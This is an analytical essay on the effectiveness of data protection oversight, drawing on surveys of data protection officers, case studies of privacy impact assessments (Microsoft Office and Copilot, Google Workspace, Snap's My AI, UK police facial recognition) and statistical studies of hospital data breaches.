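The campaign group noyb asked privacy professionals more about what happened in their companies than about their position. In November and December 2023, 1,048 people answered its 65 questions. noyb's *DPO survey* (2024) reported that 74.4% expected an authority to find "relevant violations" if it inspected an average company that handles user data.

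The 74.4% figure is the share of respondents who hold this opinion about a typical company, not the share of companies that break the law. People whose job is to look for violations may also be quick to call one relevant. Most respondents thought that the GDPR had significantly improved how companies handle personal data, and 59% believed that most companies mostly complied with its core rules. These answers are compatible with the first, because a company can follow most of the rules and still keep its former customers' data for years longer than it should.

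The answers about pressure are stronger evidence, because respondents were describing their own experience. Some 46% said that sales and marketing staff actively pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% said the same of senior management. If everyone answered the question, about 480 people reported pressure from sales and marketing. The sample can't establish how common such pressure is across Europe, but hundreds of first-hand reports show that it isn't limited to a few officers.

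More respondents also had difficulty persuading marketing departments (56%) than top managers (38.5%). A DPO who loses an argument with marketing may therefore do better by taking it to top managers. This supports the GDPR's requirement that DPOs have a direct line to them. It is also a reason to worry more about the regulators' finding that many DPOs use that line only once or twice a year.

When noyb asked what moves a company towards compliance, respondents put fines well ahead of guidance. Two-thirds (67.4%) said a fine against their own company would influence its decision-makers, and 61.5% said a fine against another organisation would. About half (52%) thought damage to another company's reputation had a positive effect. But 46% said the EDPB's guidelines were not influential, while 23% found them somewhat influential.

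In the regulators' own inquiry, though, more than 60% of respondents in the median country asked for more guidelines, and similar shares wanted FAQs and training materials. The two results are consistent if guidance and fines affect different people. Guidelines help a DPO recognise a problem, and a competitor's fine gives a product manager who would rather not fix it a reason to listen to the DPO. This explanation fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account of how officers gain influence.

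These are opinions about what works, and nobody measured whether the companies improved after a fine. "More compliance" could mean more paperwork, as it did at the Spanish companies in Bamberger and Mulligan's study. Managers have a reason to collect less data if they can be fined for collecting too much, but a fine for a missing document mainly gives them a reason to produce it.

Fines are also rare. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of the cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. Many of these cases presumably involved trivial or mistaken complaints, so a company that seriously breaks the law faces a higher risk than 1.3%. Even so, a manager who knows these numbers can reasonably expect to avoid a fine. If fines against other companies deter almost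 as well as respondents think, authorities could deter more violations by publicising the few fines they impose, which some don't do.

noyb has an obvious stake in these findings. It files complaints and has long demanded tougher enforcement, and by its own count its litigation produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that EU authorities imposed up to 2023. DPOs have a stake too, because the threat of a fine makes their advice more valuable to their employer. This doesn't make the answers false, but few of the people asking or answering had any reason to say that fines are overrated.

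### Risk assessments with a known result

In July 2025, noyb surveyed privacy professionals again. It received 1,190 responses in twelve days and excluded people who answered less than 75% of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR. That left 510 respondents, most at organisations with 500 or more employees. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, published in March 2026, reports that 82% of those working at controllers thought that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Respondents also rated DPIAs as a lot of work for limited protection.

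If they are right, the GDPR's system of prior consultation has a serious problem. A team that has settled on a favourable conclusion before it starts writing will not report a remaining high risk, so the supervisory authority will not learn of the plan.

The 82% figure is good evidence that professionals rarely see an assessment put the decision to go ahead in doubt, but much weaker evidence that assessments change nothing. The question was about risk assessments in general, and a DPIA is only one kind. noyb suggests only that the answer may explain the low rating for DPIAs. Some outcomes are also predictable for innocent reasons, such as when a company has already assessed many similar customer newsletters. And a team that is certain of approval may still have to accept a condition, such as deleting the data after 30 days instead of keeping them for years.

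Respondents also wanted regulators to make more of these judgements for them. Of those surveyed, 91% supported a list of clearly prohibited kinds of processing, and 83% wanted a list of permitted kinds. A ban makes it harder for a company to justify the answer it prefers. Respondents did not regard breach notifications as a major burden, which weakens the case for the EU's plan to require fewer of them.

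This survey's sample is clearly flawed because noyb recruited respondents through its social media accounts and a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers, and because Ireland, Denmark and Germany were over-represented. Respondents' estimates of the hours they spent on GDPR tasks also added up to more than a realistic working week. noyb reasonably disregarded the totals and used only the ranking of tasks, but the estimates show that professionals can be unreliable even about their own work.

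### Why the regulators' results look better

Part of the gap comes from who answered. On average, 61% of organisations in the regulators' inquiry said that they followed the DPO's opinions very well, while 47% of DPOs said so. Some 55% of organisations said that the DPO always had enough information, compared with 40% of DPOs. Differences between countries may explain some of this, since most authorities contacted only one group and just two contacted both. But organisations would be expected to rate themselves more favourably than their DPOs do.

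*In the DPO's Own Words* reports the answers of 1,120 DPOs surveyed in April and May 2024 by the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), a group of DPO associations. CEDPO used the regulators' questionnaire, added its own questions and guaranteed anonymity. Its results are a useful comparison with the regulators' survey.

| The DPO ... | Regulators' inquiry, mostly organisations | CEDPO, DPOs only |
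|---|---|---|
| works full-time on data protection | 46% | 42% |
| does not have to report to top management | 17% | 16% |
| is always consulted | 23% | 15% |
| drafts or carries out DPIAs | 33% | 57% |

Organisations and DPOs nearly agree on working hours and reporting, but DPOs gave much less favourable answers about consultation and conflicting tasks. National habits may explain some of the difference, since Germans and French made up 78% of CEDPO's respondents. Still, the pattern suggests that organisations answered the harmless questions accurately and were less frank about the others.

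CEDPO also asked DPOs about their independence. Only 33% said that nobody had ever compromised it, and 20% had at some point been concerned about their job. If someone did compromise their independence, 48% would report it to the regulator and 50% would not. A DPO who fears losing their job may soften an objection even if nobody has threatened them, and the regulators' question about penalties would not capture this.

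The results also depend on who runs the survey. The authorities that sent the questionnaire can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on DPOs, and ten of them had begun or were planning formal investigations. The EDPB acknowledges that answers about compliance were more positive where an authority conducted a formal investigation than where it ran a large anonymous survey. People who answer noyb's survey face no such risk, but they have usually chosen to follow a group that sues companies over privacy, and those with a grievance may be keener to respond. The regulators' sample has the opposite weakness, because an organisation that neglects its DPO is probably more likely to ignore a questionnaire about DPOs.

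The regulators and noyb would have reported different headline findings even with perfect samples, because the regulators asked mainly about the DPO's role and noyb asked mainly about results. A DPO may have enough time, a good budget and a respectful hearing from the board, and the company may still launch a product that breaks the law. Of the three steps for catching a problem, the regulators' figures on information and reporting cover the first two, whether a DPO can notice problems and pass them on. noyb's figures on pressure and predefined outcomes cover the third, what happens after that. Good results on the first two steps are consistent with poor results on the third, and one would expect that pattern because DPOs lack decision-making power.

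### French DPOs and AI projects

The newest large survey is from France, where 2,390 DPOs answered a questionnaire for the labour ministry and the data protection authority (CNIL) in November 2025. According to CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), 77% of DPOs work without a team and 66% have no budget. Among in-house DPOs, including those shared by several organisations, 85% do the job part-time and 60% spend at most a quarter of their working time on it.

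These figures cover very different jobs. The CNIL sorts DPOs into three profiles. About 16% are professionals who spend nearly all their time on data protection, almost always have a budget and mostly work at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Another 32% have very little time for the role and usually came to it recently from an unrelated field. The remaining 52% are more experienced but still have little time. Safety staff at a large AI developer have more in common with the first group, so the shortages that most DPOs report are a poor guide to oversight there. Pressure from colleagues and conflicts of interest are a better guide, because money doesn't remove them.

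*What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (CNIL, 2025) uses data from an earlier French survey, which 3,625 people answered in January 2024. It concludes that having a DPO is often profitable, particularly for companies with a positive approach to compliance. That may persuade managers to pay for the role, but a DPO can save the company money without making its users safer.

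In the 2025 survey, 58% of DPOs at organisations that used AI or planned to said that they were always or often involved in AI projects, and 42% said rarely or never. The share who were always or often involved rose from 43% among the DPOs with the least time to 72% among the professionals. More time probably helps, but the professionals also work at larger organisations with more formal procedures, so the survey can't show how much of the difference is due to time. DPOs also reported difficulties with the work, with 49% naming a lack of time or resources for AI and 39% a lack of technical understanding.

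Even so, 71% wanted the DPO's role to include checking compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, although only 27% said they knew the act well. Among respondents whose organisation had an AI strategy or was preparing one, 39% named the DPO or the data protection team among those chiefly responsible for overseeing AI projects. Overseeing could mean monitoring, which is a natural extension of the job, but if it means choosing which AI systems the organisation uses and what personal data goes into them, the DPO has the conflict of interest that the court described in X-FAB Dresden.

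## What privacy impact assessments have changed

Most privacy professionals told noyb that risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Case studies can test this, because an impact assessment produces a document that outsiders can compare with the system the organisation later used. In the best cases, an assessment led a vendor to change software used around the world. In others, the document improved, but it is much less clear that anything else did.

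### Two agencies with the same duty

In the early 2000s, two US government departments planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a scanner can read without touching them, into travel documents. The E-Government Act required a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for such systems. White House guidance told agencies to identify the privacy risks, discuss alternatives and safeguards, and explain what they decided as a result. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how the two departments handled this requirement.

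The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in every passport, holding the printed details and a digital photo. Its PIA was seven paragraphs long and did not mention RFID or any risk from it. In a proposed rule of February 2005, the department rejected encryption because the chip held only what was already visible on the passport's data page. But someone with a scanner might have read the chip while the passport was closed and picked out the Americans in a crowd. The department's staff had discussed this danger, known as skimming, by January 2003, but the PIA left it out, and the department did not ask for tests until February 2005, several months after completing the PIA.

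State did improve the passports amid public criticism. It added a shielding material to the cover, a code that limits access to authorised readers, and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. But it never considered whether a remotely readable chip was the right choice, which is the kind of question an early assessment is supposed to raise.

The Department of Homeland Security planned to use similar chips in US-VISIT, a program that recorded foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. Its two PIAs, of eight and 33 pages, described the data flows, threats and safeguards. The chip would carry only a number linked to a record in the department's database, so skimming it would not reveal a name or a photo. The department's chief privacy officer (CPO) also met with privacy and immigration groups, and Bamberger and Mulligan report that the issues these groups raised influenced later PIAs and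 the final design.

In February 2007 the department abandoned the chips. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process contributed greatly to this decision. They may be right, but the department had good reason to drop the chips even without a PIA, because tests had found them unreliable and unable to show that the person leaving was the one who had arrived.

### Why Homeland Security did better

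Bamberger and Mulligan give most of the credit to the position of the CPO, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her post by statute, the first of its kind in the federal government, and she reported directly to the department's head, Tom Ridge, who supported her. She interpreted her duty to report to Congress as a guarantee of independence, and she kept the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At State, the official responsible for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who also had other duties, and that post was then vacant for more than a year.

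Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who had run privacy programs elsewhere, and placed privacy staff inside the operating units. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer. An expert who works alongside the engineers can object to a design before they finish it.

The remaining explanation is an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up because neither Congress nor the White House was checking PIAs closely. Officials had to explain their projects to it at quarterly meetings. This is the weakest part of the account, because the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005, and Bamberger and Mulligan date both US-VISIT PIAs to 2004. The committee could have influenced the program later, but probably not those two documents. Its report on RFID in identity documents came too late to affect US passports, according to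 RFID Journal's *DHS Privacy Committee Finalizes Report on RFID IDs*.

A comparison of two departments can't separate the effect of Kelly's legal position from the effects of her ability and Ridge's support, and much of the inside account comes from an interview with Kelly. Later events suggest that the people mattered a great deal. Although the statute that created her post was still in force, the post stood empty for ten months after she resigned, her successor had little experience of privacy policy, and Ridge's successor moved authority to a central policy office.

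### Counting assessments and judging them

Official statistics give a misleading picture of both departments. For 2006, Homeland Security reported that 76% of the systems that needed a PIA had no complete or current one, compared with 16% across the government. State reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, apparently because it defined the terms differently. By that measure, State, which wrote the seven-paragraph PIA, was doing far better than Homeland Security, whose work a campaign group had called a model for others.

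The length of a PIA is a slightly better guide. CDT (2008), a digital rights organisation, told a Senate committee that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while Homeland Security's were 25 to 35. A long PIA can still be useless, but two pages can hardly describe a complicated system, its risks and the alternatives to it.

Bamberger and Mulligan cite a 2005 review of data-mining projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the PIAs of the tax authority and two other agencies did not adequately address what the law required, and that the FBI had not written one. In 2007 the GAO found that Homeland Security had developed a data-mining tool, ADVISE, without assessing its privacy risks, and warned that adding controls later could be expensive. The findings show that agencies neglected the duty in some of the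 cases where it mattered most, but they can't establish how common poor PIAs were, because these projects were unusually sensitive.

### A customer that assessed its suppliers

The strongest evidence that an assessment can change a product comes from one commissioned by a customer, the Dutch government. SLM Rijk, a unit of the justice ministry, negotiates with large software suppliers for the central government. It hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft Office, which the government used on about 300,000 workstations.

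*Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (Privacy Company, 2018) reported "alarming" results. Office recorded what individual employees did in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook and sent the records to Microsoft without telling them. It recorded between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, such as pressing the backspace key several times in a row. If an employee looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft could also collect the sentences before and after it, which might well be confidential in a ministry or a court. Customers could not inspect the data or switch off the collection.

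Privacy Company identified eight high risks. By the time it published them, Microsoft had supplied settings that reduced the flow of data, but six high risks remained. One was that Microsoft could keep the data indefinitely. Another, which The Next Web (2018) reported, was insufficient control over Microsoft's subcontractors.

Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) describes the results of negotiations that SLM Rijk and Microsoft finished in May 2019. Microsoft had previously used the data for eight purposes, including any purpose it considered compatible with the other seven. The new contract allowed three: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date and keeping it secure. It banned profiling and advertising unless the customer asked for them, and gave the government the right to audit Microsoft. Microsoft also changed the installed version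 of Office worldwide. It documented publicly what data it collected, added a tool for viewing the data and let administrators reduce how much was collected.

Privacy Company then examined the data the new version sent. It found no usernames and no text from files or emails at the two lower settings. It concluded that no known high risks remained in the installed version if administrators followed its advice. But it found little difference between the two settings, although Microsoft had described the lower one as sending no data about use of the installed software. At least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent data about their users to an American company specialising in predictive profiling. SLM Rijk advised government bodies to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version for the time being.

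These cases provide evidence on whether the product changes, which is the third step of catching a problem. Microsoft might have made some of the changes anyway, since the Dutch data protection authority had already found that Windows 10 broke the law and Microsoft had adjusted Windows in 2018. But the changes to Office addressed the specific risks in the DPIA and came within about six months of its publication. Privacy Company had an interest in reporting success, but it also published the failures. Its later *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* found a remaining high risk after years of repeat inspections.

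### Google's promises and the follow-up

Dutch DPIAs of Google Workspace, a rival to Office, also began with a list of high risks, but the regulator played a larger part in this case. Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education* reports that Google agreed to new terms and a plan of action after the data protection authority intervened in spring 2021. Google had until June 2023 to put the plan's measures in place. The agreement averted possible enforcement, according to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021).

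In *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) compared Google's promises about the version that government bodies use with what Google had done. They concluded that Google had removed all nine high risks or reduced them to low ones. Google would no longer use government employees' data for advertising or profiling, and it switched off personalised advertising by default for new users. Other fixes were less complete. A new tool let administrators inspect the data that users' devices sent to Google, but only for the previous 24 hours. Google had also promised to make legal information about the account permanently available, but had so far only improved a pop-up and agreed to further changes. In June 2024 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024) that Google had fully carried out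 the agreed measures, which somewhat overstated Google's progress.

While checking the old risks, Nas and Terra found five kinds of data processing they had not seen before, which they thought could also create high risks (*New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, 2024). Google fixed these problems or promised to, but nobody would have raised them if the government had stopped at the original DPIA. Software that a vendor updates constantly needs repeated assessment, because the original DPIA can be out of date before the vendor has finished responding to it.

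### Assessing an AI assistant

The same approach has had slower and less complete results with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office. In December 2024 the Dutch assessors identified four high risks, which SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributed mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about the personal data it processed. SLM Rijk advised that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though limited pilots could continue. It also suspended a broader assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights because the method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The difficulty is understandable, since the same assistant can summarise a meeting or draft a dismissal letter, and each use puts different people at risk.

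Microsoft replied with commitments due by 4 April 2025, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised to keep diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, with some exceptions, and to describe the data in more detail. On the accuracy of Copilot's answers, it mostly promised to discuss the problem and investigate options. Microsoft also wrote that it understood SLM Rijk would amend the DPIA to show that its concerns "have been addressed".

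The assessors lowered their risk ratings but did not rate every risk low. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), written for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, lists no high risks, two medium ones and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month retention period that Microsoft had offered as a solution. The low ratings applied only if institutions took many precautions, so part of the work had moved from the vendor to its customers.

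*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (de Ranitz, 2026) reports that both medium risks remained after another assessment in May 2026. De Ranitz presents Copilot's workplace filter as a protection because it helps stop the assistant from judging employees. In 2025, the assessors had wanted more information about the filters and a way to adjust or disable them. Both positions are reasonable, since a filter that prevents an unfair judgement can also leave something important out of a summary. Microsoft could deal with some of the Office risks by changing a contract or adding a setting, but neither will make a language model reliably accurate about people.

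These assessments also take a lot of work. *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025) contrasts the ten employees on SURF's compliance team in 2025 with Microsoft's 221,000. *SURF Vendor Compliance* (Kruithof, 2026) describes projects lasting 18 months as "no exception". SLM Rijk has continued to assess other products. In July 2026, *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use* (Tarre, 2026) reported that SLM Rijk had found that Google Cloud had no known high risks if customers applied the recommended measures.

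### A court examines a police assessment

Most organisations don't have a customer like the Dutch government to review their assessments, but a court may review them. Congress roughly modelled the American PIA on the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies also resisted at first. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agencies took those statements seriously once courts began to halt projects over them and a White House council issued detailed rules. When they wrote in 2008, nobody had challenged a PIA in an American court.

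A British court ruled on a DPIA in 2020. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). The software compared the faces of people at public events with a police watchlist. Edward Bridges took the police to court over its use on two occasions. The first court to hear the case accepted the police's DPIA under a lenient test, which an assessment would fail only if its author's approach was "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking".

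The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), disagreed about the result and found the DPIA deficient. The police had assumed that their use of the system was lawful, but the court found that it wasn't, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore failed to assess the resulting risks properly or to provide safeguards against them. The police did explain in it how the system worked, acknowledge that people might find it intrusive, and argue that it was necessary and proportionate. The judges also rejected some of the criticisms made by Bridges and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

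This standard is demanding because the author of a careful assessment can fail it by getting a disputed point of law wrong. But the missing safeguards were practical. One category on the watchlist was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, and a critical reader inside the force could have asked who that category excluded.

The police had also written an equality assessment in April 2017 and never wrote another. The Court of Appeal found that they had failed in their duty to consider properly whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. Bridges did not have to prove that it did. The lower court had seen "an air of unreality" about his complaint, but the appeal judges thought it raised a serious issue of public concern. The two courts reached opposite conclusions from much the same paperwork, so judges may not reliably detect a weak assessment.

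The challenge succeeded, but the remedy was limited. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Order* (2020), the court declared that the police had used the system unlawfully and that the DPIA had not complied with the law. It did not order the police to stop using facial recognition or tell them how to redesign the system.

### Snap's fifth assessment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had more power over Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. Snap launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). Snap had completed its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only three days before the launch, as the law firm Anthony Collins notes in *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, so it had little time to change the chatbot in response to the assessment.

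In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO threatened to prevent the use of My AI, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Snap submitted its fifth data protection impact assessment on 22 November, almost nine months after the launch. The ICO accepted it and closed the case in May 2024, without ordering Snap to withdraw the chatbot.

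IAPP's *Snap My AI ICO decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* reports that Snap's revised assessment gave a much more detailed account of what the company did with personal data. In the fourth version, Snap had not properly explained how it rated the likelihood and severity of harm. Pinsent Masons adds that the fifth version adequately considered how long Snap kept data.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot changed. The case concerned Snap's duties to assess risks and, where necessary, consult the regulator, so the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) judges whether Snap described its data processing, assessed the risks and set out safeguards. Snap could have met each requirement by explaining its existing safeguards better. It may also have added new ones, and the ICO attached to the decision a notice for My AI users, which is a visible part of the product.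 But the lawyers emphasise improvements in the detail of the description and the reasoning behind the ratings, and none of these requires a different chatbot. The case is good evidence that a regulator can force a company to write a proper DPIA, but weak evidence that doing so protected teenagers.

### What the successful assessments had in common

The reviewer's bargaining power and what it asked for seem to have mattered most. Even a powerful reviewer will probably get only a document if that is all it requests. SLM Rijk could advise a large customer not to use a product, and it asked for changes to contracts and software. The ICO could stop My AI, which was probably a stronger threat, but it complained that Snap's assessment was inadequate, and Snap responded with a better one.

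Assessing a product early helps, but the Dutch cases show that a late assessment can still lead to safeguards. Government employees had been using Office for years when SLM Rijk commissioned the DPIA, and Microsoft still changed the product. A late assessment is much less likely to lead anyone to drop a product. Adding a setting or rewriting a contract is relatively easy at any stage, but replacing a basic design is harder, which may be why the State Department responded to criticism of its passport chip by protecting the chip instead of reconsidering it.

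Publication lets people outside the negotiations use the findings. The Dutch reports gave schools, companies and other governments a list of problems they could raise with the same vendors, and let parliament compare the minister's assurances with the evidence. CDT could criticise the passport PIA because State had published it, though only after the proposed rule came out, when the main choices had been made.

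The Dutch assessors were also independent of the vendors and had no product to launch. Many customers have no such help. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) offers public bodies a template for assessing Microsoft's own product. It broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator, and a small council may well write a better DPIA with it than without it, but the supplier is then suggesting which of its own risks the customer should consider. The Dutch assessments are not fully independent either, because SURF wants the vendor to support each final document. This gives the vendor a reason to cooperate and a chance to press for softer wording.

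Homeland Security achieved some of this independence with an insider, whose statutory post and direct access to the department's head protected her. Her position was closer to that of a company's oversight officer than anything in the Dutch cases. A company that assesses its own product usually has no customer negotiating over the findings and no consultancy checking whether it kept its promises. The Dutch successes therefore support giving outsiders access and bargaining power more than they support trusting companies to assess themselves.

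## Statistical studies of safeguards, compliance and data breaches

A few cases like SLM Rijk's, in which Microsoft changed some settings, can't show whether organisations with better safeguards generally have better outcomes. Some studies look for a general pattern by comparing the safeguards that thousands of organisations adopt with the data breaches they later have. A breach here means any unauthorised access to sensitive data, whether a hacker breaks in or an employee loses a laptop. Most of the studies cover American hospitals, because US law requires hospitals to disclose breaches and an industry database records which technology each hospital uses. They mainly test security measures, which are only one part of a privacy program.

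### More technology and more breaches

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. The sample grew from 3,998 hospitals to 5,882 over that period. The researchers counted how many security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption, fingerprint scanners and software that detects intruders. They matched the hospitals to 938 breaches, most of them from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit.

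Hospitals with more technology had more breaches, although the researchers expected them to have fewer. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. This association grew slightly stronger over time, though the evidence for that trend was weak.

Hospitals with more security technology may have more breaches because they buy the technology after a breach. Angst and colleagues checked this by comparing the technology a hospital had in one year with its breaches in later years, and vice versa, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals may attract hackers by advertising advanced security, or that hackers may take heavy security as a sign of data worth stealing, but they didn't test either idea. Hospitals with more technology may also notice breaches that others miss, since the technologies counted included intruder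 detection.

### Why a safer organisation can report more breaches

Outsiders can count only the breaches that an organisation discovers and discloses. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, describes the chance of observing a breach as the product of two probabilities:

P(observed) = P(occurs) × P(detected, if it occurs)

Suppose a hospital has ten breaches a year and detects two. It hires better security staff, who reduce breaches to five and detect three. The hospital now has half as many breaches but reports 50% more. The numbers are invented, but low detection rates are realistic. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten.

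Good oversight should prevent breaches and detect more of the rest, so a rise in reports after a company strengthens its program could mean more breaches or better detection. A fall is better evidence of improvement because better detection would have raised the number, although the company may also have become less willing to disclose breaches. Counts of safety incidents at AI companies have the same problem, since a developer that monitors its models closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't.

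The total also depends on how researchers count. When a health system (a group of affiliated hospitals) had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one at every member hospital, because most hospitals share an index of patients across their system. They counted 515 hospitals with breaches for 2005 to 2010. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, who used the same databases but apparently did not count every hospital in a breached system, had counted 234. Angst and colleagues' method may also explain why their yearly figure dropped from 202 in 2006 to 37 in 2007, since a single incident at a large system can add dozens of hospitals.

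Even a perfect count of breaches would miss much of what a privacy program is for. Breach studies can test how well an organisation protects the data it holds, but not whether it should have collected the data. A running app that publishes a map of its users' routes has not had a breach, although anyone can see where the users live. It also wasn't a breach when Office sent Microsoft records of what employees did, because Microsoft had designed it to do so.

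### Inferring which hospitals were symbolic

Angst and colleagues thought the value of security technology would depend on whether a hospital built it into its daily work or had it mainly for show. They couldn't observe this directly, so they inferred it from the hospitals' breach records.

Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, which assumes that the hospitals belong to hidden groups and estimates each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. They specified two groups. In one, the risk of a breach climbed steeply through the period, while in the other it rose from 2005 to 2006 and then stayed roughly level. Hospitals were more likely to fall into the group with the rising risk if they were small, old, for-profit or faith-based, belonged to a smaller health system, or lacked unusual technology. Angst and colleagues had predicted from theory that hospitals like these would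 adopt technology symbolically, so they called this group symbolic and the other substantive.

Part of the result is circular, because the breach records that got worse in the symbolic group also determined which hospitals were in it. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the encryption software. The hospitals' characteristics provide some independent support for the labels, because six of the seven predictions about them were correct. But a small, old hospital may have more breaches because it has little money and outdated computers, even if its staff take security seriously. The seventh prediction was that teaching hospitals would be symbolic, but they were more often substantive. Angst and colleagues explained this by saying that teaching and research require good computer systems. That is plausible, but they also had a reasonable explanation for the opposite result.

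The symbolic group must also have been small. Its estimated risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach that year, so if the model roughly fits the data, the symbolic group can't have included much more than one hospital in twenty. Waldman describes symbolic compliance as widespread, but the model's symbolic group seems to have been a few hospitals with unusually bad records. Many hospitals with superficial security were probably classified as substantive.

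In the substantive group, Angst and colleagues found no significant change in breach risk over time with more technology, although they had predicted a fall. In the symbolic group, more technology went with a growing risk. They interpret the substantive group's result as a benefit that takes at least a year to appear, because breaches were becoming more common overall and these hospitals avoided the increase.

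Block told the University of Alberta, where she works, that symbolic adopters have fewer breaches than serious adopters at first. She said that serious adopters make mistakes while they integrate a new system into their work. She compared symbolic adopters to people who buy a burglar alarm for the sticker and never turn it on, and said that the sticker deters burglars until they look through the window.

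The evidence for this early advantage is weak. In 2005, hospitals with more technology had more breaches in the substantive group but not in the symbolic one. But only nine hospitals had recorded breaches that year, and the two groups' risk did not differ significantly at an average level of technology. From 2006 onwards, the symbolic group did worse. Any early difference could also have come from detection, since a hospital that takes security seriously is more likely to notice a breach. Block's advice not to abandon a new system because of a bad first year is sensible either way.

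### Compliance in mature and immature hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied how complying with the law, as distinct from buying technology, was related to breaches at 243 hospitals. Compliance and breaches could each affect the other, so the study used simultaneous equations to estimate both effects.

Better compliance significantly improved security at hospitals with immature security operations. It had no effect on security at hospitals with mature operations, although breaches there did reduce compliance. One interpretation is that compliance gets a disorganised hospital to take basic precautions that a well-run hospital has already taken. If so, the companies with the most sophisticated privacy programs would gain the least from another compliance check.

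The study's main weakness is that it measured perceived compliance. Managers who have just dealt with a breach may rate their own compliance lower even though nothing else has changed, which could account for the effect of breaches on compliance at mature hospitals. A confident manager might also rate a weak program highly, which would make any benefit from real compliance harder to detect.

### Voluntary investment and outside pressure

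In a 2014 study of 2,386 healthcare organisations, Kwon and Johnson compared security investments made before any breach with those made in response to one. They used a Cox model, which estimates how an organisation's characteristics affect its risk of failure at each point in time. Early investment was associated with fewer security failures and was more cost-effective than investment after a breach. It was less effective when the organisation was under external pressure to invest.

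Organisations that invest before they have to are probably better managed in other ways, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the investment from that of good management. Organisations that invest after a breach have also already shown a weakness. Angst and colleagues later found that early investment helped only the hospitals they classified as substantive. This fits the idea that management matters, but the finding depends on that classification, which has problems of its own.

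Kwon and Johnson's finding on outside pressure comes from comparing voluntary investment with investment made under pressure. A regulator usually has to choose between pressure and no investment, and investment made under pressure may still be better than none. The finding may therefore be compatible with Bamberger and Mulligan's view that outside pressure helps privacy officers, and with what DPOs told noyb about fines, despite the apparent conflict. The type of pressure probably matters too, since a hospital can satisfy a rule that requires a particular system just by buying it.

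### What happened after hospitals attested

US hospitals could also attest that they had reached "meaningful use" of electronic health records, a federal standard that included protecting patients' data. Attestation resembles parts of a privacy program, because in both an organisation vouches for practices that outsiders can't easily see. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the standard with similar hospitals that hadn't, and compared how their breaches changed over time.

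| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

Accidental breaches may have risen at first because employees made mistakes while learning a new system, as Block suggested about serious adopters, or because the hospitals had started to notice mistakes they used to miss. The later fall is more encouraging, because a hospital that had become better at noticing accidents should have reported more of them.

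The lack of any link with malicious insiders is easier to understand. An employee who looks up a neighbour's records out of spite may be authorised to use the system, so controls that keep strangers out won't help much.

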